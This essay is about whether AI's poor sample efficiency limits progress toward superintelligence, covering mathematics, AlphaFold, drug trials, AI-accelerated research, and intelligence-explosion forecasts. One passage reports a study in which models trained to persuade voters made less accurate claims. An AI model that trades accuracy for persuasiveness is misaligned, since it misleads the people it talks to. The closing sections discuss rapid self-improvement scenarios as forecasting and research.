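None of these problems came with a solution to imitate, but the models had trained on a huge mathematical literature, and much of their success seems to come from using a known idea somewhere new. The mathematician Roman Sauer gives an example in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). Sauer's favorite trick replaces a type of geometric space with an object from another field. The trick and two papers that rely on it turned up in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that, in Sauer's words, "could not be farther apart".

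The model had only two papers to draw on, whether it recalled them from training or looked them up, yet it applied a rare technique in places where the technique's inventor hadn't thought to use it. This is good evidence that a model can use an idea after only a few exposures to it, at least if it has already learned the surrounding mathematics.

Programming offers similar evidence. TTT-Discover produced a program for an Nvidia chip that beat the best human-written one, with no faster example to copy, but it needed 25,600 attempts. Both results show that a model can succeed without learning efficiently when it can make thousands of attempts and a reliable check separates the good ones from the bad, so they aren't evidence that models have become efficient learners.

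### Asking questions and founding fields

In *Mathematics is Much More than Proof* (2026), Ord objects that proving statements is only one part of mathematics, and not the most important. Someone also has to choose which statements are worth proving. There are more possible statements short enough to fit on one line of a journal page than there are particles in the observable universe. A machine that settled one every microsecond would still be working after the stars had burned out, so it needs a way to find the interesting ones without considering all the others.

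Ord also measures this in bits. If a theorem takes 300 bits to write down, the question of whether it is true already contains 299 of them, and the answer adds the last one. But bits are a poor measure of difficulty, since the answer to Riemann's question was a single bit and took 167 years to find.

Creating a new field is harder still. Ord points out that the basic ideas of curved, fractal and higher-dimensional geometry could have been explained to Euclid in an afternoon of drawing in the sand, but people took another two thousand years to think of them. There are few examples of such discoveries, and without a benchmark to score them, developers have no obvious reward to train on. Ord concludes only that there is very little evidence that AI can do this kind of work, and he allows that the situation could change quickly.

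Group theory, the mathematics of symmetry, shows how slow the checking can be. In the conversation with Patel, Sanderson explains that Joseph-Louis Lagrange began studying equations by looking at what happens when you swap their solutions. About fifty years later, Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula solves equations of the fifth degree, and the teenage Évariste Galois found the deeper theory behind this. Galois's papers were rejected, partly because they were hard to follow. Mathematicians took around a century to agree on the theory's value, and physicists and cryptographers later found major uses for it. A training program that rewarded work according to the opinions of the time would have discouraged Galois from continuing his research.

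Mathematics is only partly an easy case, because proofs are quick to check but evaluating a new concept can take longer than evaluating a drug.

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel replies to Ord that AI has solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to do any of this. (OpenAI's model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours.) This is a good reply to anyone who thinks proof alone can't achieve much. It doesn't answer Ord's main claim, but Patel isn't really trying to, since he agrees in the same essay that inventing topology matters more than settling a list of conjectures. He argues that other fields, especially AI research, need fewer new concepts than mathematics does.

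Sanderson suggests getting around the lack of a reward by having a system endlessly extend Mathlib, a large library of mathematics written in Lean, and add its own definitions and conjectures. The computer would guarantee that every step was correct. Most of the additions would probably be worthless, so another model would have to judge which ones were interesting, and that leads back to Ord's problem.

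### What AlphaFold learned from

Laboratory results take longer to check than proofs, but sometimes data that is easier to collect contains much of the same information. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and finding that shape by experiment can take months or years. Scientists had worked out only about 170,000 structures when DeepMind developed AlphaFold 2, which John Jumper and colleagues described in 2021. Even so, AlphaFold 2's median error in a blind test was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method.

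Besides learning from structures, AlphaFold compares each protein with related ones from other species. Suppose positions 12 and 80 touch in the folded protein, and one has a positive charge and the other a negative one. A mutation that reverses one charge weakens the contact unless the other reverses too, so the two positions tend to change together as the protein evolves. A program that detects this pattern can infer that the positions are close together, even if nobody has measured the protein's shape.

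Reading a protein's sequence is far cheaper than determining its structure. One of AlphaFold's databases covered 2.2 billion sequences, or about 13,000 for every known structure. AlphaFold's accuracy dropped substantially when it could find fewer than about 30 related sequences for a protein.

DeepMind supplemented the real structures by having a trained version of AlphaFold predict the shapes of about 350,000 other proteins. DeepMind then trained a new version on a mixture of the high-confidence predictions and the real structures. The network's design also had some geometry built in, so it didn't have to learn that turning a protein around doesn't change its shape.

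AlphaFold is strong evidence that a model can far exceed human ability with limited direct data. But it depended on a record of which mutations worked, out of the enormous number that occurred over billions of years of evolution. There is no comparable record of how human lungs respond to drugs that nobody has made.

### Learning from a small table

Many fields have only a small table of data, not a large database of related cases. A hospital might have records of 200 patients, with a dozen measurements for each and a column for whether the treatment worked. TabPFN, which Noah Hollmann, Samuel Müller and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025, is a transformer built for such tables.

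TabPFN trains on more than 100 million artificial tables before it receives any real data. For each table, software invents a random network of causes and effects, calculates the data it would produce, and hides some of the entries, which TabPFN learns to predict. Given a real table, TabPFN reads the rows as context and fills in the missing answers without changing its weights. Training on the artificial tables in effect gives it a prior about what patterns in data usually look like.

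On tables with up to 10,000 rows, TabPFN made better classifications in 2.8 seconds than a combination of the strongest older methods did after four hours of tuning. This shows that a network can learn well from a few hundred examples if it has already been trained on enough artificial ones. TabPFN was compared only with other programs, so the result doesn't show that it would beat a doctor who can also talk to the patient.

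TabPFN can't add information that the table lacks. If half of the 200 patients improved, the treatment's true success rate could be 43% or 57%, whatever software analyzes the results.

### Robots

Robot developers can replace real experience with simulation for some skills. In 2021, researchers at ETH Zurich and Nvidia took under four minutes to train a four-legged robot to walk on flat ground, using thousands of simulated copies on one graphics chip. The learned gait also worked on the real robot. Walking suits simulation because the physics of stiff legs on hard ground is fairly simple. Folding a shirt or plugging in a cable depends on friction and on how soft materials bend, which are harder to simulate accurately.

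Companies therefore record people operating robots by remote control or doing tasks by hand. In 2025, the company Generalist AI announced that it had trained a model on 270,000 hours of object-handling data, nearly three times as many hours as a 16-year-old has been awake. Companies now have millions of hours of data, but this is still too little for open-ended work.

Training on related data can reduce how much data a robot needs from the job itself. Physical Intelligence, another robotics company, used only about 400 hours of data from mobile robots doing household tasks to train its 2025 model π0.5. In the first stage of training, 97.6% of the examples came from other sources, such as other types of robot and pictures from the web. A robot running the model could then clean kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had never been in, though not reliably.

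Robots can also learn by trial and error, but slowly. A robot making one attempt a minute without stopping would need ten years to make as many attempts as DeepSeek's R1-Zero made during training. A thousand robots would need less than four days, along with many people to reset the task between attempts. A developer with enough money can overcome this obstacle, but not the delay in studying a disease that takes a year to get measurably worse.

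### A drug trial that computation can't shorten

Rentosertib is a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the protein the drug blocks and to design the molecule. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that getting from choosing the protein to having a candidate drug took about 18 months. The usual time is three to five years, according to *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop*.

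The drug then had to be tested in people. After safety tests that included 78 healthy volunteers, researchers gave the drug or a placebo to 71 patients for 12 weeks. They divided the patients equally among three dosing schedules and the placebo, according to *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*, so each group had about 18 patients. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* reports that the amount of air patients could forcefully breathe out rose by 98.4 milliliters on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 milliliters on the placebo.

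The difference of about 119 milliliters is encouraging but uncertain. Suppose individual patients' results typically vary by 200 milliliters, for reasons such as infections or how hard they blew. The standard error of a difference between two groups is

200 × √(1/18 + 1/18) = 67 milliliters

A 95% confidence interval would then run from roughly −12 to 250, so the drug might do nothing. With 160 patients in each group, the standard error would fall to 22. A better model can't remove this uncertainty, because that requires data from patients who haven't taken the drug yet.

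Insilico Medicine (2026) announced that the first patient in Phase 3, the final stage of testing, had received a dose by September 9, 2026. The trial will follow 320 patients at 47 centers for 52 weeks each and measure how quickly their lung capacity declines, according to the Chinese financial news site 金融界 (Jinrongjie, 2026). The first patient won't finish until September 2027, and the lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if all goes well. Designing the drug faster with AI would not have shortened this stage.

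A system learning drug development by trial and error would need many clinical trials. One hundred trials of 320 patients each would require 32,000 patients with a fairly rare disease.

The best hope for faster feedback is probably an early sign that predicts the eventual result. Rentosertib also lowered the levels of several substances in patients' blood that are associated with scarring. If such changes reliably predicted who would still be breathing well a year later, researchers could test drugs in weeks. But researchers first have to follow patients for a year or more to find out whether the changes do predict this.

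### Companies, elections and wars

AI labs hope that training on enough replayable tasks will produce a model that can also handle situations it can't practice. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel writes that such a model could give Lyndon Johnson better advice than his own judgment on winning his 1948 Senate race in Texas, or build SpaceX if given $100 million in 2002. Patel considers it an open question whether training transfers this well.

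So far, there is more evidence of basic competence than of expertise. In 2025, Anthropic let Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office. It found suppliers and took requests, but it also sold metal cubes below cost, let customers talk it into discounts and lost money. By December, newer models with better tools were mostly avoiding losses. This is progress at a job they hadn't specifically trained for. But running a small shop is much simpler than building a rocket company, and a shop makes similar sales every week, so mistakes are easy to notice and fix.

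Forecasting offers a broader test because researchers can score thousands of predictions, even though each event happens only once. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the best language models predicted events better than the general public but worse than *superforecasters*, people with exceptionally good forecasting records. It projected that models would match superforecasters around the end of 2026.

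Human experts may also be easier to beat here than in fields with good feedback. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock analyzed predictions by 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. On average, they did little better than chance and worse than simple statistical rules. Experts also struggle to learn from a few ambiguous events, so a model might match their predictions without learning much from each election. But forecasting scores don't measure the ability to get people to do things, which was the main reason Johnson was good at politics.

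Some unrepeatable events have parts that recur, such as the thousands of conversations a campaign has with voters before a single election day. In 2025, a team led by Kobi Hackenburg tested 19 language models in political conversations with almost 77,000 people. Training models specifically to persuade made them up to 51% more persuasive, but the methods that increased persuasion also tended to make the models' claims less accurate. A campaign that trained a model only on its conversations with voters might get a very convincing model whose inaccurate claims cause a scandal shortly before the election.

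Developers can also turn politics and war into games. Meta's Cicero learned Diplomacy, a strategy game in which players negotiate alliances and often break them, from about 125,000 recorded games and practice against itself. In an online league in 2022, it ranked in the top 10% of players who had played more than one game. But Diplomacy has seven players and fixed rules. In a real war, a country might invent a weapon or change governments, and a simulator can include only the surprises its designers thought of.

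### Which substitutes work where

| Substitute for examples | Mathematics and code | Drugs, robots and laboratory science | Companies, elections and wars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking many attempts | Works very well for proofs and programs, poorly for new concepts | Works at the speed of the experiment | Works for parts that recur, such as conversations |
| Simulation | Rarely needed | Works for walking, less well for handling objects, and can't replace patients | Teaches skills such as negotiation, but leaves out many surprises |
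| Transfer from other training | Works very well | Helps robots in unfamiliar homes | Gives basic competence, with little evidence of expertise |
| Related data | Plentiful | Decisive for protein structures, scarce for new drugs | Many past events, few of them closely comparable |

An AI system that needs a lot of data to learn can still surpass experts in a field with few direct examples, as has already happened in mathematics and protein structure. Both successes relied on plenty of related data and a dependable way to score results. Drug developers can get much of the related data, but they still have to wait to find out whether a new drug works. A new company's outcome is hard to learn from even once it is known, because a founder who succeeds may have been lucky.

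A field can also become easier to learn. If researchers found a blood test that reliably predicted lung function, much of the work on fibrosis drugs would become more like mathematics, with many quick attempts and a trustworthy way to check them. By contrast, nobody has a test that reliably predicts whether a two-week-old company will still exist in ten years.

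## Whether learning efficiency limits the route to superintelligence

An AI system that can prove famous conjectures but can't build a young company is not a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, which requires far exceeding people in nearly every field. If the system falls short because it needs too many examples, poor learning efficiency could limit how far AI gets. The argument for such a bottleneck goes like this:

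- A superintelligence has to master situations that nobody prepared it for.
- Many of these situations offer very little data.
- Thinking faster doesn't produce more observations.
- So speed can't replace efficient learning, and a system that needs a thousand times as much experience as a person will stay behind people in these situations.

A superintelligence would almost certainly have to handle new situations, although a model with broad enough training might find few of them entirely new. Data is often scarce, as it is for companies, elections and wars. Thinking adds no observations, but fast thinking could still partly make up for slow learning if the learner has not already extracted everything useful from the observations it has. A detective, for example, can sometimes solve a case by thinking harder about clues that everyone else has seen.

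### Getting more out of the same observations

Two essays from 2008 disagree about how much thinking can achieve with little data. In *That Alien Message*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a civilization of very intelligent people who receive a few pictures from outside their universe and use the long gaps between them to work out a great deal about the senders' physics. Yudkowsky claims that an ideal reasoner watching a falling apple on a webcam would consider general relativity as a possible explanation by the third frame.

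This claim is only about which theories the reasoner would consider. Three frames can't distinguish Einstein's theory from Newton's, however long anyone studies them, because general relativity changes the motion of a falling apple near the Earth's surface by roughly one part in a billion. Over a one-meter fall, that is a nanometer, about a millionth of the distance one webcam pixel would cover.

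In *Thinkism*, Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, criticizes the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. Using aging as his main example, he argues that nobody could work out how the body ages by reading every existing paper and thinking about it, because the papers don't contain the answer. Finding it requires experiments, which are limited by how fast cells grow. Kelly accepts that AI can speed up science, but not that it can skip the experiments.

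The history of general relativity supports both of them. In 1859, the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported that Mercury's orbit was shifting about a hundredth of a degree per century more than Newton's theory predicted. Some astronomers looked for an unseen planet, but Einstein explained the discrepancy in 1915 with a new theory of gravity. For those 56 years, scientists had the observation but lacked the idea that explained it. However, Einstein's theory also predicted how much the Sun would bend starlight, and astronomers had to wait for a solar eclipse in 1919 to measure it.

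AlphaFold is a more recent case in which existing data contained much of the answer. Faster thinking would have helped far more there than in the rentosertib trial, where most of the answer was not in existing data.

### The least data an ideal learner needs

*Solomonoff induction*, which the mathematician Ray Solomonoff developed in the 1960s, puts a limit on how much data an ideal learner needs. The learner considers every program that could have generated its observations. Before seeing any data, it gives each program a weight of 2^(−length in bits), so each extra bit halves the weight. It then combines the predictions of all the programs according to their weights, and raises the weights of programs that predict well.

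Suppose the shortest program that describes the true rules is K bits long. The learner's combined prediction includes that program with a weight of 2^(−K), so

probability the learner gave the data ≥ 2^(−K) × probability under the true rules

Taking logarithms turns this into a limit on the learner's total error. Across all its predictions, it can lose at most K bits of accuracy compared with someone who knew the rules from the start. If the rules of a game fit into 1,000 bits, the learner can make at most 10,000 predictions that are, on average, a tenth of a bit worse than that person's. So how much data an ideal learner needs depends on how complicated the rules are, not on how many alternatives it has to consider.

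The problem is the amount of computation required. There are about 10³⁰¹ programs of 1,000 bits, and no general procedure can determine whether a given program will ever finish running. Speed alone helps little. A machine that tries programs blindly, but a million times faster than another, can search programs only 20 bits longer in the same time, because 2²⁰ is about a million. To make up for less data by thinking more, a learner needs a good search method as well as a fast processor.

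Some information has no short description. A list of a million random seven-digit phone numbers takes about 23 million bits to store, and no reasoner can deduce the numbers it hasn't seen. Much of what an employee learns is like this, such as which supplier delivers late or which manager has to approve a contract. A learner that already understands companies needs only the details that its knowledge doesn't predict, but it still has to observe those details or be told them.

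The bound is also measured in information rather than time, so even simple rules could take centuries to learn from events as rare as elections. Thinking can therefore replace data when the rules are simple or the learner already has informative observations, but not when the missing details are arbitrary or nobody has run the necessary experiment. Current language models are far from the ideal limit, so they could learn much more from the data they already get.

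### Letting AI researchers solve the problem

The bottleneck argument also assumes that the inefficient learner must itself become the superintelligence. AI labs hope that it can instead help find a better learning algorithm. A system that automates AI research needs to know how to build a system that could learn to win an election, for example, but doesn't need to know how to win one itself.

Research on learning efficiency is well suited to this because experiments are quick to run and score. Training a network with 1.4 billion parameters on ten passes through 200 million tokens, about as much language as a person encounters, takes about 1.7 × 10¹⁹ operations, or roughly half a day on one modern AI chip. A lab with 100,000 such chips could run about 200,000 of these experiments a day, all starting from the same data. Qiushi Engine's narrow lead in the BabyLM contest is a small example of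 what AI can already do in this field.

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel argues that AI research resembles the part of mathematics at which models are already best, because labs will use a training trick that works even if nobody understands why. Persistence and knowledge of many fields may therefore be enough to make important discoveries. Patel cites the AI researcher Sholto Douglas, who thinks people could have invented the transformer about two years earlier. Researchers had already identified attention as a useful way to carry information across long sequences.

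A new learning algorithm would also have to work outside the experiments in which the AI found it. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) distinguishes between a trained network and the algorithm that trained it. A network trained to play chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's training algorithm can learn either game. The transformer was designed for text but also works for images, sound and robot control. Humans can learn string theory, although evolution never selected their learning algorithm for that ability.

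These are good examples, but they may not be typical, because these algorithms became famous for working widely. A trick that helps a model predict text from a small corpus might not help it learn a job. The ensemble that achieved a tenfold gain in the Slowrun contest is better at predicting web text, but nobody has shown that it would learn more from a week at the museum. Forethought proposes developing algorithms on some digital tasks and testing them on very different ones, such as accounting software and World of Warcraft, before trying them in the physical world.

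Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* also reports that Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, expects AI to need new paradigms to become sample-efficient but thinks they will arrive quickly, because people show that such learning is possible. Human learning is good evidence that a better algorithm exists but much weaker evidence about how long it will take to find, since birds showed that flight was possible thousands of years before people could build an airplane.

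### How much AI is speeding up AI research

Labs already use AI heavily in their own research. Patel cites OpenAI figures showing that the 10% of its researchers who used coding agents most increased their use from about $1,000 a day at the start of summer 2026 to over $7,000 by the end of August. Anthropic reported that by August Claude was leading more than 26% of its AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. But heavy use of AI does not necessarily mean that researchers get much more done.

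METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tries to measure the effect on progress itself. METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power and AI use. Their main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. They compared its growth since October 2025 with its earlier growth:

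| Analysis | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other reasonable methods | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

METR is confident that faster growth in training computation didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current speedup. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as the historical rate, AI contributes 80% of the extra 0.9, which by itself would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) also arrive at 1.7 in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*.

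The public evidence leaves a lot of room for doubt. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers. Models are also increasingly close to the maximum score on Anthropic's benchmarks. The lower figure for all developers could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic invited METR in while preparing to sell shares to the public, though METR took no payment.

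The result surprised people who follow this closely. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that individual researchers must be getting a much larger boost. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but didn't work on the assessment. The argument has several steps:

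1. Progress comes from both better software and more computing power. If each previously contributed half, and computing power keeps growing at the old rate, software has to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra's own range is 2 to 3 times, after allowing for uncertainty about the speedup and AI's share of it.
2. Better software comes from both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, output grows with the square root of the work. Researchers therefore have to work 4 to 9 times as fast to improve software 2 to 3 times as fast.
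3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months of this, Cotra estimates that the necessary boost is about 10 times.

Anthropic staff informally estimate their own speedup at about 12 times, which lends some support to Cotra's answer. However, that answer is sensitive to the assumption that researchers' work and experiments matter equally. If experiments mattered twice as much as work, a 2- to 3-fold improvement would require researchers to work 8 to 27 times as fast.

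None of this shows that models have become better learners. AECI measures what they can do, not how much data they needed to learn it, and Anthropic could have raised the score by training models on more practice tasks. Bot Mutiny also reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, though researchers told METR that they saw "signs of life". The assessment still provides evidence that systems with poor sample efficiency can already speed up AI research considerably, which is the first requirement of the plan to automate it.

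### Whether faster research would keep accelerating

AI progress can speed up for a while without becoming an intelligence explosion. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that feedback could overcome the difficulty of finding new ideas. Better software lets a lab run more AI researchers on the same chips, and those researchers improve the software further.

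The outcome depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total amount of research done doubles. If r is 1.5, each doubling of efficiency takes about 1.6 times as much research as the last one, because 2^(1/1.5) is about 1.6. But there are now twice as many AI researchers, so it takes only about 80% as long. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before, even though AI does all the research.

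*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* estimates r from the growth of software efficiency, researchers and computing power. The estimate is close to 1 when all the inputs grow together. But in a software intelligence explosion the hardware stays roughly fixed, and AI researchers would need computing power for experiments. Accounting for this lowers the estimate to about a third, which is far too low for acceleration.

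That would be a serious problem, but the result depends on how much researchers can achieve with a fixed number of chips. If they can design smaller or better experiments, the historical relationship between research and computing power may not hold. The post proposes giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets to test this. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, and its supply of chips isn't fixed.

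### Learning techniques that nobody has written about

Even with enough computing power, poor sample efficiency could slow automated research. Forethought identifies two ways this could happen.

Slow learning could limit the route to superintelligence because an AI that invents something new would have little material to learn from. Models understand the transformer well because they have trained on millions of blog posts, tutorials and programs that explain or use it, not because they read the original paper. If an AI invented a replacement, this material wouldn't exist, and the AI might be worse at improving its own invention than at improving the transformer. Physicists understand general relativity better today than Einstein did in 1917, so even the inventor of an idea may need time to master it.

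Forethought calls this a "paradigm tax". A lab could teach a model the new technique by having AI write millions of examples that use it, but that takes computing power, and training on purely synthetic text often works less well than including some human-written text. A lab could also avoid techniques that would take many examples to teach, but then it might miss the best ones. A sufficiently sample-efficient learner could learn a technique from the original write-up alone.

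The other obstacle is that AI would run out of experts to copy. Filtering web pages, paying experts for demonstrations and building practice tasks from human-written software all rely on skill that people already have. Once a model is better than the experts, it has to make better data than anyone has produced before. It could do this by thinking for a long time about each demonstration and then training a new model to give the same answer quickly. In areas such as mathematics, reliable checks can also identify work that is better than any expert's.

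This problem may be larger than it looks, because forecasts of an intelligence explosion often extrapolate past software progress. Epoch AI thinks most of that progress may have come from better data. If it did, and much of the better data came from selecting the best human text, the forecasts depend on a source of improvement that will run out. Forethought accepts this possibility but notes that data quality is already near expert level in many areas. If progress in those areas hasn't slowed, the effect is probably small.

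Forethought concludes that both problems would slow progress but not stop it from accelerating, because they would make every later step harder by about the same amount. To see how much depends on that assumption, suppose each step normally takes 80% as long as the last, and the problems begin at step 3.

| Step | No added difficulty (months) | Every step takes 50% longer from step 3 | The added difficulty grows by half at each step |
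|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| 4 | 5.1 | 7.7 | 11.5 |
| 5 | 4.1 | 6.1 | 13.8 |
| 6 | 3.3 | 4.9 | 16.6 |

If the difficulty stays constant, progress slows once and then accelerates again, as Forethought expects, but if it grows, every step after the second takes longer than the one before. The paradigm tax is unlikely to grow, since better learning methods should reduce it over time. Growing difficulty seems more plausible for data quality in areas without a reliable check. For example, a lab might need a year to find out whether an AI chose a good research direction, and the further the AI's judgment exceeds that of people, the fewer examples of better judgment there are.

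Forethought would be surprised if the two problems more than doubled the length of a software intelligence explosion. It is less confident that AI will advance far enough to start one. Judging which experiments are worth running is an important part of AI research, and there is much less data on it than on programming. If skills learned in reinforcement learning don't transfer well, labs might have to build practice tasks for most of a researcher's job, which could significantly delay automation.

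### What people expect, and what would count against them

Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November 13, Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Patel's view of how well models learn had not changed. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel still considers them worse than people at almost everything and notes that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't do a video editor's job. Patel now thinks AI research can accelerate before anyone fixes the learning problem.

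One commenter objected that people who use AI at work every day don't see anything like the progress Patel describes. Patel replied that this progress doesn't require AI to be good at most jobs, because narrow progress in AI research leads to systems that are better at everything. Cindy Wu raised a harder objection on X. She argued that improving a score is the easy part, and that someone first has to turn a vague goal such as general intelligence into a measurement that a system can't game, and then find data to train on.

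Patel answers that good measurements already exist. A lab can test how well a model predicts new text, how quickly it masters a video game it has never seen, or whether a model trained only on text from before 1700 can discover general relativity. The video game test is particularly useful because it measures learning efficiency directly. But none of these tests covers a job with unclear goals and results that take months to arrive, so Wu's objection still has some force. Patel would look wrong if labs automated most of their research and these scores kept rising, but models still needed thousands of examples to learn an unfamiliar job.

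The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, changed its forecasts mainly because of METR's assessment. Lifland and colleagues all expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027 unless labs deliberately slow down. A company would then rather keep its AI researchers than have the best human researchers without AI. They give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Three months earlier, the chance of a 1.7-fold speedup by November 2026 was under 4% even in their most aggressive model.

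The forecast extrapolates from several trends. Recent improvements in research judgment give July or September 2027, Anthropic's automation figures give late 2027, and employees' estimates of their own speedup give mid-2028. These methods are less independent than they look, since they rely heavily on about a year of data from one company. If METR returned to Anthropic in mid-2027 and found that progress was still only twice as fast as before, that would be evidence against the forecast.

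Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the project's authors, expects data inefficiency to "melt away" as automated research speeds up. He discusses this with Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Erdil gives a 10 to 20% chance that AI will rapidly improve itself over the next three years using a fixed pool of chips and a roughly fixed amount of real data, while Kokotajlo thinks this is more likely than not. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. He doesn't deny that AI speeds up research, but thinks there is too little evidence that the feedback would continue through improvements of many orders of magnitude. Several large software gains in a row, each arriving faster than the last without a matching increase in chips, would be strong evidence against Erdil's view.

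LeCun has long argued that language models alone won't reach human-level intelligence and that AI needs systems that learn how the world works, as children do. If he's right, automated researchers might keep improving language models without finding what is missing. The models that scored high on ARC-AGI-3 learned unfamiliar games from very little experience, which counts against the strongest version of this view. A language model that learned to control an unfamiliar robot in a few hours would be much stronger evidence against it.

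Erdil's predictions for 2027 may provide a test sooner. He expects AI to be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online store, and to control robots that fold laundry at about human speed. If that happens, it will matter how much practice the systems needed. Beating a new game after ten hours of play would suggest that the gap in learning efficiency between AI and people is closing, but a system that reached the same skill only after ten thousand hours on each game would still learn much more slowly than people do.

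## What a breakthrough in learning efficiency would do

If a lab discovered an algorithm that could master any new game in ten hours, it could use the algorithm at full scale almost immediately. The lab would already have the chips, text and recordings, because today's inefficient algorithms need huge amounts of all three. Language models went from barely existing in 2018 to GPT-4 in 2023, but in those five years developers also had to build giant data centers and train thousands of engineers to use them. A lab with the new algorithm would already have both, which is the main reason to expect a sudden jump.

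### From a million examples to ten

The size of the jump would depend on how much efficiency improved. Suppose a skill now takes a million examples to learn, and one worker produces ten a day, 250 days a year.

| Improvement in efficiency | Examples needed | Time for one worker to produce them | Time for 100 workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000,000 | 400 years | 4 years |
| 10 times | 100,000 | 40 years | 5 months |
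| 1,000 times | 1,000 | 5 months | 1 day |
| 100,000 times | 10 | 1 day | 5 minutes |

Without an improvement in learning efficiency, developers can teach models only skills that many companies share, such as suggesting code, as Cursor Tab does. A tenfold improvement would let a model learn how one large insurer handles its claims. With a 1,000-fold improvement, it could learn one person's job in about the time a new employee takes. With a 100,000-fold improvement, it could learn from things that few people do more than ten times, such as running a presidential campaign.

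Better learning wouldn't make campaigns happen more often, but a model that learned as much from each past campaign as a good manager does could study hundreds of them.

AI could also become useful suddenly even if researchers improved its learning efficiency gradually. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander's blog, imagines an assistant that learns 100 times more slowly than a person. Someone would have to show it a task 500 to 1,000 times instead of 5 to 10, and correct a bad habit 200 times. Few managers would put up with this, so most of the benefit might come only as efficiency approached the human level. This matters less for common jobs, because 100 employees could each give ten demonstrations, and every copy of the model would benefit.

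### Human efficiency with a lab's computing power

A model that learned as efficiently as a person could still have far more experience than any person. Ryan Greenblatt makes this argument in a comment on Patel's June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast. Greenblatt thinks human-level sample efficiency would presumably produce "very superhuman AIs" from 10²⁶ operations of training. Greenblatt roughly estimates the computation in a human lifetime at 3 × 10²³ operations, so 10²⁶ would give one model about 330 lifetimes of learning.

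Nobody has seen a learner like this, so "very superhuman" is a guess. It also assumes that the model needs about as little computation to learn as a brain does. Greenblatt adds that if efficient learning takes a lot of computation, superintelligence might not follow so quickly. If it took 1,000 times as much as a brain uses, 10²⁶ operations would cover only a third of a lifetime of learning, and 10²⁷ would cover about three lifetimes.

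### A brain in a box in a basement

Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) describes a much more extreme scenario, in which a small group builds a superintelligence with a few chips and almost no warning. Byrnes doesn't expect language models ever to become superintelligent. The argument is roughly:

1. A fairly simple, very general learning algorithm must exist, because the brain runs one. Its design fits in a small genome, and without modification it has allowed people to invent farming, science and rockets.
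2. Once someone finds it, training a system to human level will take about one consumer graphics card.
3. Getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence will take somewhere between zero and 30 person-years of research. *AI 2027* assumed millions of person-years for language models.
4. This will therefore take two years at most, and a single training run might be enough.

In the third and most unusual step, Byrnes argues that language models became capable quickly by imitating human text, but that getting beyond imitation is much harder once they have absorbed what people know. A brain-like system would have to work almost everything out for itself, as AlphaZero did. Human level would be hard to reach that way, but a system that reached it could probably keep improving. Byrnes's example of learning without imitation is Nicaraguan Sign Language, which deaf children created without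 a grammatical language to copy.

Byrnes's training budget is about 2 × 10²² operations, a thousandth of GPT-4's. A gaming card that performs 2 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would take about three years to do that many. Ten Nvidia H100 chips, which are much faster, would take just over three weeks at full speed. Byrnes expects researchers to use something like ten H100s, which a small company could afford.

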